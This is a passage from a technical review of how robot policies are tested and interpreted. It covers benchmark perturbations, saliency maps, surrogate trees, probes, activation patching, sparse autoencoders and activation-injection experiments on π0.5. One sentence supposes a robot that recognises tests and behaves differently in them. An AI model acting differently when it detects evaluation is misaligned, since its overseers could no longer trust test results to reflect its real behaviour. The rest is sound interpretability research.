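The simulated physics can also make a task too easy. A hammer in RoboTwin weighed one gram. Raising its weight to a realistic 600 grams reduced π0.5's success at hitting a block with it from 79% to 27%. In LIBERO, giving a mug a realistic weight reduced success at putting it in a microwave from 94% to 60%. The policies had learned from demonstrations with the lighter objects, so part of each drop may come from unfamiliar weights.

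### Newer models

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites totals of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, compared with 69.6% for the best model in the original paper before retraining. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO. That model did worst, at about 61%, when the robot started in a different pose. The *ΔWAM* model still did worst when the camera changed, also at about 61%. LIBERO-Plus has also become a target, since VLANeXt's developers chose the design that did best on it out of many they tried.

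Progress is slower on tasks where objects are swapped. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scores 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus but only 9.5% when objects swap positions. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports 18% for changed positions on LIBERO-PRO. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a newer version of that benchmark, several models still score zero on some of the altered Goal tasks.

The clearest improvements have come from training data that varies where each object appears. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations and trained a small policy on the result. It scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5. With swapped objects, it scored 94% in the Object suite but 36% in the Goal suite, slightly less than π0.5. Both researchers work for the company that built the policy, and they report a single training run, tested only in simulation.

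Chen, Hou and colleagues added mirrored and shifted scenes that kept the instruction but required a different movement. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. Their first attempt failed because mirroring the Object scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The policy then had no clear cue for which movement to make, and its success on the ordinary tests fell from 94% to 24%. The full method also worked on a physical arm, where success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40 with the same number of demonstrations. This is consistent with the can example, because if the can stands in many places during training, always going to one spot no longer matches the demonstrations.

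### The same problem outside robotics

Underdetermination affects machine learning in general. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) described modern training as underspecified, meaning that many models can predict about equally well but differ in their internal structure or later behavior. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) applies this idea to models that scientists use as measuring instruments.

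She trained two simple models to infer air temperature from different but partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors, then tested both on readings from a later period. The models had similar average errors, similarly reliable uncertainty estimates, and similar losses of accuracy when she added noise to the readings. By the usual standards they were interchangeable, but their disagreement changed systematically with the true temperature.

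For example, suppose one thermometer reads a degree high on cold days and a degree low on hot days, and another does the reverse. Both are wrong by one degree on average, but they always disagree by two. A scientist comparing winter with summer would measure a smaller temperature difference with the first thermometer than with the second.

Žliobaitė proposes an extra requirement called measurement stability, which means that models from equally acceptable training runs should give approximately the same measurement for the same observation. Testing a single model cannot establish this. She chose the two sensor sets to demonstrate the problem, so the experiment shows that it can occur but not how common it is. A model without this stability may still predict well.

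### What better tests can settle

A well-chosen test can rule out a particular explanation of how a policy works. Singh and Kanjilal tested their own system, which receives a list of object positions as well as camera images. They left the images unchanged and gave each object on the list the position of the next one. Success in the original LIBERO Object scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy replaying a memorised movement would still have done well in those scenes, so the drop is strong evidence against replay.

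When they removed the list, success in the same scenes stayed at 96.5%. The policy must therefore have a way of succeeding there without the list, which the test with the wrong positions couldn't reveal. So their further conclusion, that the policy computes its actions from the list, can't be the whole explanation.

No finite set of tests can exclude every alternative, because two policies can behave identically in every scene anyone tries and differ in the next. For many purposes this is tolerable. If a robot succeeds in several hundred randomly chosen kitchens, its owner can be fairly confident about similar kitchens without knowing how it works, as long as the robot doesn't recognise tests and behave differently in them. The success rate is much weaker evidence about a kitchen unlike any of those. To predict what the robot will do there, the owner would need to know which features of a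 kitchen it responds to.

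## Explaining a system from its behaviour and inputs

The most direct way to find out which features of a kitchen a robot responds to is to change one of them, keep everything else the same, and see what the robot does. Researchers can do this without looking inside the network. The method predates computers. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed his ability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been picking up cues from the questioner's posture.

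### Controlled behavioural experiments

Pfungst changed what the questioner knew and left the horse and the sums alone. A robotics researcher can do the same by moving a tin of soup without touching the lighting, the camera or the instruction. The effect of the move on the success rate is

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{tin moved})) - P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{tin in usual place}))$$

where *do*, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the tin's position and doesn't just wait for scenes where it happens to differ. In recordings from ordinary use, the tin might mostly be out of place in dark or untidy kitchens, and then nobody could tell which difference made the robot fail.

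It can be hard to change only one thing in a scene. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use the term "fat-hand" for a change that accidentally alters other relevant features. For instance, moving the tin might partly hide it behind the milk. A change may also make the scene harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. Agents trained with several algorithms scored much lower on the simplified games, but people did not. Since the new versions were easier, the most likely explanation is that the agents had relied on shortcuts that no longer worked.

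These experiments test only the factors that someone thought to change. They show what a policy responds to but not how the network computes the response, so some researchers change both the instructions and the network's internal activations.

### The ForageWorld agents

In a long and complicated task, researchers may not know which factor to change until they have a good description of what the agent does. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods for describing behaviour from neuroscientists, who have the same problem with animals. They built ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 squares in which the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has eaten, so it has to leave and come back later. Each episode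 has a new map.

The reward at each step depends on the agent's health *h*, food *f*, water *d* and energy *e*:

$$r = 0.1\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(h-5) + \mathrm{sign}(f-5) + \mathrm{sign}(d-5) + \mathrm{sign}(e-5)\big)$$

Each agent received a reward of 0.5 while all four levels were above half, and 0.2 less for each level below half. The formula gave no reward for exploring, remembering or planning. The agents were "model-free", meaning they had no separate component for simulating what would happen next. Their only memory was a set of 512 numbers that the network updated at every step.

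Simmons-Edler and colleagues began by dividing the agents' paths into phases. In a new map, an agent first walked in widening loops that returned to its starting point, much as ants and bees do in unfamiliar surroundings. It then mostly walked directly between patches where it had found food. To study how agents chose among these patches, the team fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the history of every patch. Agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and to avoid those where they had met more predators. The regression finds associations in recorded choices, so a firmer test would be to remove the cows from one patch and see whether the agent stopped returning to it.

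In the team's controlled experiments, agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Agents that couldn't harm predators survived about as long as the others, which suggests that agents usually avoided predators rather than fighting them. When the team let agents see only what was in front of them, there were large differences in how they searched that their final scores didn't show.

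Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested whether the agents plan by training a simple linear model to predict, from the 512 memory numbers alone, where the agent would be some number of steps later. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and machine learning researchers would call the model a probe. The model predicted positions 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence of implicit planning.

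Decoding an agent's future position doesn't prove that the agent plans, because an agent with regular habits is predictable either way. If an agent always walked clockwise around the map, its current position would be enough to predict where it would be in 50 steps. The result also depended on an additional training objective, which was to estimate the agent's current position relative to its starting point. Without this objective, decoding accuracy fell to chance, yet the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. So either the agents didn't need the decoded information to move as they did, or they stored it in a form that a linear model couldn't read. The objective did improve performance in large arenas, so the position information was probably useful.

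Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article with the same title, acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple rule of thumb. An agent walking toward food might have planned its route or might be deciding at each step. One test would be to block a distant part of the route where the agent could see it, and check whether the agent changed course before reaching the block.

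### Scoring the parts of an input

Input attribution takes less effort than a behavioural experiment because it doesn't require running the robot again. The method starts with one input, such as a camera image, and one output, such as the strength of a leftward movement, and scores each pixel by its influence on the output. The result is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the image.

The simplest score is the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

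$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the image and *S* the network's output. For each pixel, this is how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. If a system computed 3*a* + 0.5*b* from two inputs *a* and *b*, the gradient would be 3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, which is a complete description of that system. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one image. Suppose a network is already certain that it sees a tin. Making the label slightly redder changes nothing, so the label's gradient is close to zero even if the label was what made the network certain.

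Integrated gradients address this by adding up each pixel's gradients along a path from a baseline image *b*, such as a black one, to the real image:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\,b + t(x-b)} dt$$

Here *i* is the pixel, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. Somewhere on that path the network goes from detecting no tin to detecting one, and the label gets credit for its part in the change. However, the scores now depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero.

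Occlusion needs no gradients. A researcher covers or blurs one region *i*, runs the network again, and records the change:

$$E_{\text{occ}}(i) = S(x) - S(x \text{ with region } i \text{ covered})$$

Covering parts of an image in turn requires a separate run for each part. The experiment is also strange because, as Atrey and colleagues point out, no real scene would produce the covered image. A robot that hesitates when a grey square hides the tin may be reacting to the tin's absence or to the square itself.

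### The photographer's tag

Attribution can be very useful for finding shortcuts. The best-known case is the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe how they confirmed this. They compared two image classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a share. In a deep neural network, the horse and rider had the largest shares, whereas in an older type of model the largest shares were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag.

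The team then cut the tag out of the pictures, which made the older model much less confident that they showed a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse. These edits provided evidence that the older model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software to group similar ones. It revealed a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed by inspection. The photographs had padding at their edges to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that took its colour from the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

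### Heatmaps that look right

A heatmap that highlights a sensible object is easy to believe. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so any map that still looks the same can't reflect what the original network had learned.

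Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed completely because their maps didn't change however much of the network the team randomised. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores regions using one of the network's later layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, as the signs of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) soon became unrelated to the original signs, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The maps from the two failed methods also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

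In another test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data, so a network could only memorise them. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map is the same whether the diagnoses are real or random, it can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Atrey and colleagues found that researchers studying game-playing agents rarely tested their interpretations. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, and only three (7%) had further experimental support. Some interpretations could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

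Atrey and colleagues then tested three interpretations themselves. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues had described tunnel digging as a strategy that their own agent learned. If the tunnel caused the saliency, the saliency should move with it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency varied considerably with its location. This is evidence against the usual reading of the map, but it is not decisive evidence against the claim that agents aim at tunnels, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

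The result for Amidar, a maze game, is more troubling. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The team altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. All four made the agent do worse, to different degrees, but the saliency maps stayed almost the same. The maps correctly showed that the displayed score mattered, but not how the agent used it or how much a given change would hurt the agent's performance. The third interpretation was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, but the team found almost no such relationship. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring, but that explanations need experiments.

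### What recent work has repaired

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to both criticisms in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, which reduces a heatmap to a few numbers, such as one for the ball and one for the paddle. They compute these numbers for the same game images throughout training, so any change in the numbers must come from the network's weights and can't merely reflect outlines in the images. They also repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods and compare the numbers with the agent's behaviour, for instance by recolouring the bricks in Breakout.

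In Atari games, a modified Pong and simulations of human movement, the method revealed differences between learning algorithms, unintended strategies caused by the reward, and over-reliance on redundant senses. These patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. But a person still has to choose in advance which objects to count, so a shortcut that involved none of them would be easy to miss.

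Adebayo and colleagues' test has also become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds that the saliency maps change a lot when the model's weights are randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but a map can depend on them and still be wrong.

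*Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a model during training for saliency maps that match the relevant part of the image. To check that this changed more than the maps, the researchers added noise to different parts of the test images. Noise on the foreground reduced the new model's performance more than the original's, and noise on the background reduced it less, as would be expected if the new model relied more on the foreground.

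Most of these repairs add experiments to the maps, but the experiments have their own problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that when researchers score a map by altering the highlighted pixels, the score depends on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Two teams that make different choices could therefore rank the same saliency methods differently.

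### Readable copies of a policy

Saliency maps describe one decision at a time. To describe a whole policy, researchers can train a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the policy. They run the original policy, record what it observed and did in many situations, and fit the surrogate to those records. Half of the 34 surrogate methods that Saulières lists use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A reader can follow the questions in a small tree to see why it gives a particular action.

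The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[T(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

Here *T* is the tree, *π* is the original policy, and the bracket equals one when the two agree in situation *s* and zero otherwise. Suppose we record 1,000 moments from a robot arm in a kitchen, and in 50 of them a person's hand is in the way.

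| Situation | Moments | Original policy | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 950 | Keep moving | Keep moving |
| Hand in the way | 50 | Stop | Keep moving |

The decision tree agrees with the policy 95% of the time, but it is wrong whenever a hand is in the way. Someone who read the tree would conclude that the robot never stops for people. The opposite error would be worse. A tree that predicted stopping for every hand could have the same fidelity to a robot that never stopped for them, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the robot stops for people.

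One remedy is to weight each disagreement by how much less reward the tree's action would bring than the policy's. If hitting a hand loses 100 points, the tree in the example loses an average of 5 points per moment. Another tree might also disagree with the policy in 50 moments, but only about which of two equally good routes to take, and it would lose nothing. However, if researchers calculate these losses from the original network's own estimates, the network's errors carry over into the losses.

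Small disagreements also add up when the tree has to predict a whole run. If a tree with 95% fidelity disagreed with the policy at random moments, it would have a 0.6% chance of matching the policy for 100 steps in a row. After a disagreement, the tree and the policy may be in different situations, including ones that never appeared in the records.

Decision trees work best when their inputs mean something to people. A tree that splits on whether the tin is left of the gripper is readable, but one that splits on the brightness of individual pixels isn't. Researchers who want to explain a policy that uses camera images therefore have to give the tree a list of object positions or similar facts. If the policy responds to a shadow that isn't on the list, the tree can't represent this. A larger tree may match the policy more often, but as it grows it eventually becomes as hard to read as the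 network.

### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the system to act differently. One can look for the smallest such change:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$$

where *x* is what the robot observed, *x′* the altered version, and *d* a measure of the difference between them. For a robot that reached left for the soup, the answer might be "if the tin had been 12 centimetres further right, the arm would have reached right". This tells an operator something a heatmap doesn't, namely how large a change would have mattered. Saulières notes that such explanations are still under-represented in reinforcement learning.

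Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, observe that someone who asks why a robot did something usually wants to know why it did that instead of something else. They distinguish this from asking what the robot will do and why, which the robot can answer from its current plan by listing its goal and the conditions for each action. To explain what would have happened otherwise, the robot has to go back to a past situation, change one thing and work out the consequences, perhaps in a simulator. Only three of the nine approaches they tabulate can do this.

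The smallest change may not be a helpful one. Networks sometimes change their output when an image changes in ways people can't see, and a list of slightly altered pixels explains nothing to an operator. Researchers therefore have to restrict the search to realistic changes, such as moving an object. Even then, many different changes might have led to the same action. The arm might also have reached right if the milk had been closer or the instruction had named the salad dressing, and an operator who hears only about the tin could misjudge which inputs affect the robot's behaviour.

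One of the three approaches finds answers quickly by using a kind of decision tree as a surrogate for the opaque model. These answers are strictly true only of the surrogate, so confirming one would require making the change and running the original policy.

### Teaching people a policy by example

Researchers can also show people examples of what a robot does and let them work out the rule. How much people learn depends heavily on which examples they see. Suppose a simulated taxi loses one point for every step and an unknown number of points, *m*, for crossing mud. If it takes six steps to avoid a patch of mud when it could have crossed in four, *m* must be at least 2. If it then crosses mud in four steps when the clean route would have taken eight, *m* can be at most 4. These two examples place *m* between 2 and 4, whereas people would learn nothing about *m* from a hundred trips on dry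 roads.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives the general form of this reasoning, which assumes that the taxi always takes the best available route:

$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \geq 0$$

The vector *w* holds the points for each feature, such as a step or a mud square, and each *μ* counts how often those features occur on a route. Every example rules out the values of *w* under which another route would have been better. Software can choose examples that rule out the mistakes people are likely to make.

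Narayan tested whether people learn better if they also study mistakes, as some school pupils do in mathematics. In an online study, 39 participants learned the rules of two simulated robots, the taxi and one that could ride a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that nobody could guess their values. All participants saw the same demonstrations, then practised on new maps. One group only predicted the robot's route, and another also explained each prediction in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, taken from common errors in an earlier study, and had to explain and correct the mistake. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

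The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly on either test, or in how their results changed between the tests. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test and the other group got slightly worse. Narayan writes in the abstract that this suggests better retention, but chance could easily have produced a difference this large (*p* = 0.59). Only eight of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions came back, which makes that group's average particularly uncertain. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

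The written explanations were more informative. Most people who wrote them reasoned about costs and rewards, for example judging that a detour wasn't worth the extra steps. People who reasoned this way tended to predict the robot's behaviour better than those who copied earlier examples or only restated the goal. This fits the assumption behind the choice of examples, although people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to reason that way.

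Teaching people about a robot that learned by imitation would be harder. Narayan knew the taxi's exact rewards and best routes, and so could choose informative examples and mark the answers. A VLA that has only copied demonstrations has no such reward to recover, and it doesn't reliably choose the best action. Researchers could still show people the arm with the soup in its usual place and again with the soup moved, then ask them to predict what it will do in a third scene. They would have to run the robot to check the predictions.

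## Explaining a system from its internal computation

Researchers can study how a network gets from a scene to a movement by recording every number it computes and changing any of them while it runs. This kind of study is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for it, under which researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control it.

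Most VLAs are transformers, networks that break their input into small pieces called tokens. A token might be a patch of the camera image, part of the instruction, or one of the robot's future movements. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Every layer adds its results to these lists, which together make up the residual stream. Activations change with every image and instruction, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training. In π0.5, a vision-language network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert generates the next 50 movements. The expert has 18 layers, with 1,024 activations per token.

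A much smaller network can show how the main tools work. Suppose it has two activations, *p* and *q*, and its later layers use only *p*, pushing the arm left with a strength of max(0, *p* − 2).

| Instruction | *p* | *q* | Leftward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the soup | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Pick up the milk | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Linear probes

A linear probe, like the one that predicted where the ForageWorld agents would go, tests whether a simple formula can recover some piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations *h* for many inputs where they already know the answer *y*, such as which object the instruction named. They then choose the weights *w* and the constant *c* that give the best predictions

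$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + c$$

and check the predictions on new inputs. In the small network, a probe that received only *q* could guess "soup" whenever *q* was above 2, and it would always be right. But the arm would move in the same way whatever the value of *q*. A successful probe shows that information is present, and it takes an intervention to show that the network uses it.

Real VLAs have the same gap. Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of five VLAs to identify the type of instruction, such as normal, empty or negated. The probes were right more than 99% of the time. Yet when the team told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

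One way to test for use is to erase what the probe found. If *u* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, researchers can replace the activations with

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

which leaves a linear probe nothing to read along *u*. Other probes by Grant and colleagues predicted π0.5's movements from its activations almost perfectly, accounting for 97 to 98% of the variation. When the team erased those directions during live attempts, the robot failed. This suggests that the network relies on them, although the same directions might also carry other information that the robot needed. Erasing random directions of similar importance would be a useful comparison.

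### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers start with a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differs from it in a single respect, such as the object named. They repeat the corrupted run with one layer's activations taken from the clean run, and measure how much the result changes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect of patching layer *ℓ* as

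$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M\!\left(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\right) - M\!\left(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

where *a* stands for the layer's activations and *M* is any measure of the output. In the small network, we could run the milk instruction and copy in *p* = 5 from the soup run. The push would rise from 0 to 3, so the effect of *p* is 3. Copying *q* would change nothing, although a probe could read the instruction from either.

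Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, which adds up quickly in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) = \left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

The gradient is the slope of *M* in the corrupted run. Multiplying it by the difference in activations gives a first-order approximation of the effect, which assumes that the slope stays the same up to the clean value. If *p* were 3 in the milk run, the slope would be 1 and the estimate would be (5 − 3) × 1 = 2, which is correct. In the table, *p* is 1 in the milk run. This is below the threshold of 2, so the slope is zero and the estimate is (5 − 1) × 0 = 0, although the true effect is 3.

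### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only probe for or patch something they have thought of. Looking at each neuron in turn is a poor way to find what they missed, because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few features at a time.

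A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. In the version that Grant and colleagues used, slightly simplified, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h - c)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W^\top z + c$$

Each row of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *c* is a learned offset. TopK keeps the largest values, 64 in most of their tests, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *W* and *c* to make the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to the activations *h*.

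Suppose a layer has two activations and an SAE has learned three features, which researchers have named soup (1, 0), milk (0, 1) and basket (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) could be represented as three units of soup plus four of milk, or as five units of basket. An SAE that may use only one feature will use basket, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly.

Researchers still have to name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues treat these names as hypotheses until someone tests them, and results from Grant and colleagues support that caution. For several concepts, such as opening something, they found a single feature in π0.5 that perfectly identified which of ten LIBERO tasks involved the concept. But on another LIBERO suite, the success rate was 93% with features matched to concepts switched off, so the policy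 evidently didn't need the features with the clearest names to complete those tasks. Switching off features that tracked the arm's movements lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points.

### Replaying one task in another's scene

Grant and colleagues also ran the largest set of experiments on the internal computation of VLAs, to find out whether a policy moves the robot toward the named object or replays a movement toward a memorized place. They ran more than 420,000 attempts with five VLAs and ACT, a smaller policy that receives no instructions. Nearly all the attempts were in simulation, on four sets of tasks.

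In the main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A. They then put the robot in scene B with the instruction for task B. At every step *t*, they replaced the live activations *H* in the chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

For π0.5, they did this in the last two layers of the action expert, for all 50 movement tokens. They reasoned that if the activations represented the task as a concept, the robot would apply it to the objects in scene B, but if the activations represented a path, the arm would go to where the object had been in scene A.

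The team classified the result by comparing the direction of the robot's movements with its uninjected movements in each task, leaving out near-ties.

| Model | Moved as in task A | Succeeded at task B |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |

The result for π0.5 comes from 1,968 attempts and hardly depends on how the team counted ties. X-VLA's result does depend on it, because 60% of its steps were near-ties, and its rate drops to 39.5% when the team includes them. GR00T's rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when measured by the velocity of the robot's hand instead.

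SmolVLA and GR00T followed task A far less often, but they still never completed task B, so the injection disrupted them without reliably redirecting them. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its vision-language and action layers alternate, but it may come partly from their method. In the other VLAs they overwrote a layer's whole output, while in SmolVLA their software let them overwrite only what one part of the layer added to the residual stream. ACT can't serve as a comparison because the injection left its movements unchanged.

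The team also tried the method on a physical UR10e arm. They trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. They then swapped activations between two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm did the injected task instead of the instructed one.

| Activations | Stacking injected | Toy task injected |
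|---|---|---|
| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight exceptions, the arm reached for the toy but couldn't grasp it. In another 50 trials, someone moved the object in the injected task 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position every time. When two blocks had traded places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

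### Whether the replay was inevitable

Overwriting the last layers of a network at every step might make the policy replay task A regardless of how it normally chooses its movements, so these results may be weaker evidence than they look that π0.5 ignores where objects are.

For π0.5, the details of the method suggest that it would. The action expert starts from random noise and adjusts it in several steps until it becomes a set of movements. During the recording, these adjustments turned the noise *ε*<sub>A</sub> into the movements *m*<sub>A</sub>, so together they added *m*<sub>A</sub> − *ε*<sub>A</sub>. With the final layers overwritten, the network makes the same adjustments whatever its cameras show. From new noise *ε*<sub>B</sub>, it must therefore produce

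$$m = \varepsilon_B + (m_A - \varepsilon_A)$$

This formula does not depend on scene B. Grant and colleagues give an equivalent formula to explain why they reused the original noise on the physical arm. In a simulated check with the same noise, the network reproduced task A's movements exactly.

Suppose a robot always finds the soup by sight and steers toward it. By the last layer, its activations would contain the movement toward the soup's position during the recording. If someone moved the soup and then injected those activations, this robot would also reach for the old spot. The 99.6% result is therefore consistent with both a policy that looks for objects and one that remembers places.

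In one of the team's controls, random activations the same size as the recorded ones disrupted π0.5's task, but its movements resembled task A's no more often than expected by chance. Evidently, a large disturbance alone doesn't produce task A, so the content of the recorded activations matters. But both kinds of policy would produce this result.

The team also varied the strength of the injection by mixing recorded and live activations. At quarter strength, 4 of 35 attempts resembled task A, and at half strength 34 did. Grant and colleagues interpret this as a graded pull. They mixed the activations in two layers in a row, so the second mixture started from a stream that was already partly recorded. The recorded share was therefore probably closer to three-quarters at half strength and about 44% at quarter strength. Simple mixing could account for both results, since most attempts followed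 task A only when the recorded share was more than half.

In one test, 87% of attempts still counted as task A after their recorded steps were shuffled, so an attempt could pass without repeating A's movements in order. A stricter comparison of whole paths also favoured task A in 87% of 338 attempts, though in fewer than half of the 24 attempts at longer tasks. Cutting the training demonstrations from 1,693 to 168 did not change the main result, but one would expect that if the replay was inevitable.

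The trials without injection provide more direct evidence: when someone moved the object and the team gave π0.5 the ordinary instruction, the physical arm reached for the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues conclude that the fixed coordinates come from the injected activations. That conclusion weakens their broader claim that the experiment explains why VLAs fail when LIBERO's objects move. The injection shows that the last layers of π0.5 encode an almost finished movement that nothing downstream corrects, but it doesn't show how the policy produced that movement.

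Other results in the study do support some dependence on familiar arrangements. In one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one consecutive set, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring sets. Changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the robot's hand ended up. These findings are behavioural, so they don't depend on the injection.

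### Putting an instruction back

An intervention can reveal more if it leaves most of the network free to respond to the scene. In scenes that allowed several tasks, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then added a single direction to the activations of the instruction tokens in an early layer of the vision-language network. They calculated this direction from the difference between runs with the true instruction and runs with filler.

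| Edit to π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This is much better evidence about how the policy works. The added direction selected the task, and the rest of the network still had to generate suitable movements from the camera images. The team also restored the task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though these models needed different edits, while editing OpenVLA-OFT had no effect.

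Adding the direction also worked only in some layers. It failed in initial tests in layers 9 and 13 but worked in layers 2 and 5, so π0.5 seems to use the instruction in its early layers. The experiment restored a task that the policy already knew in that scene. It didn't test whether the direction could override a different instruction or produce a new task.

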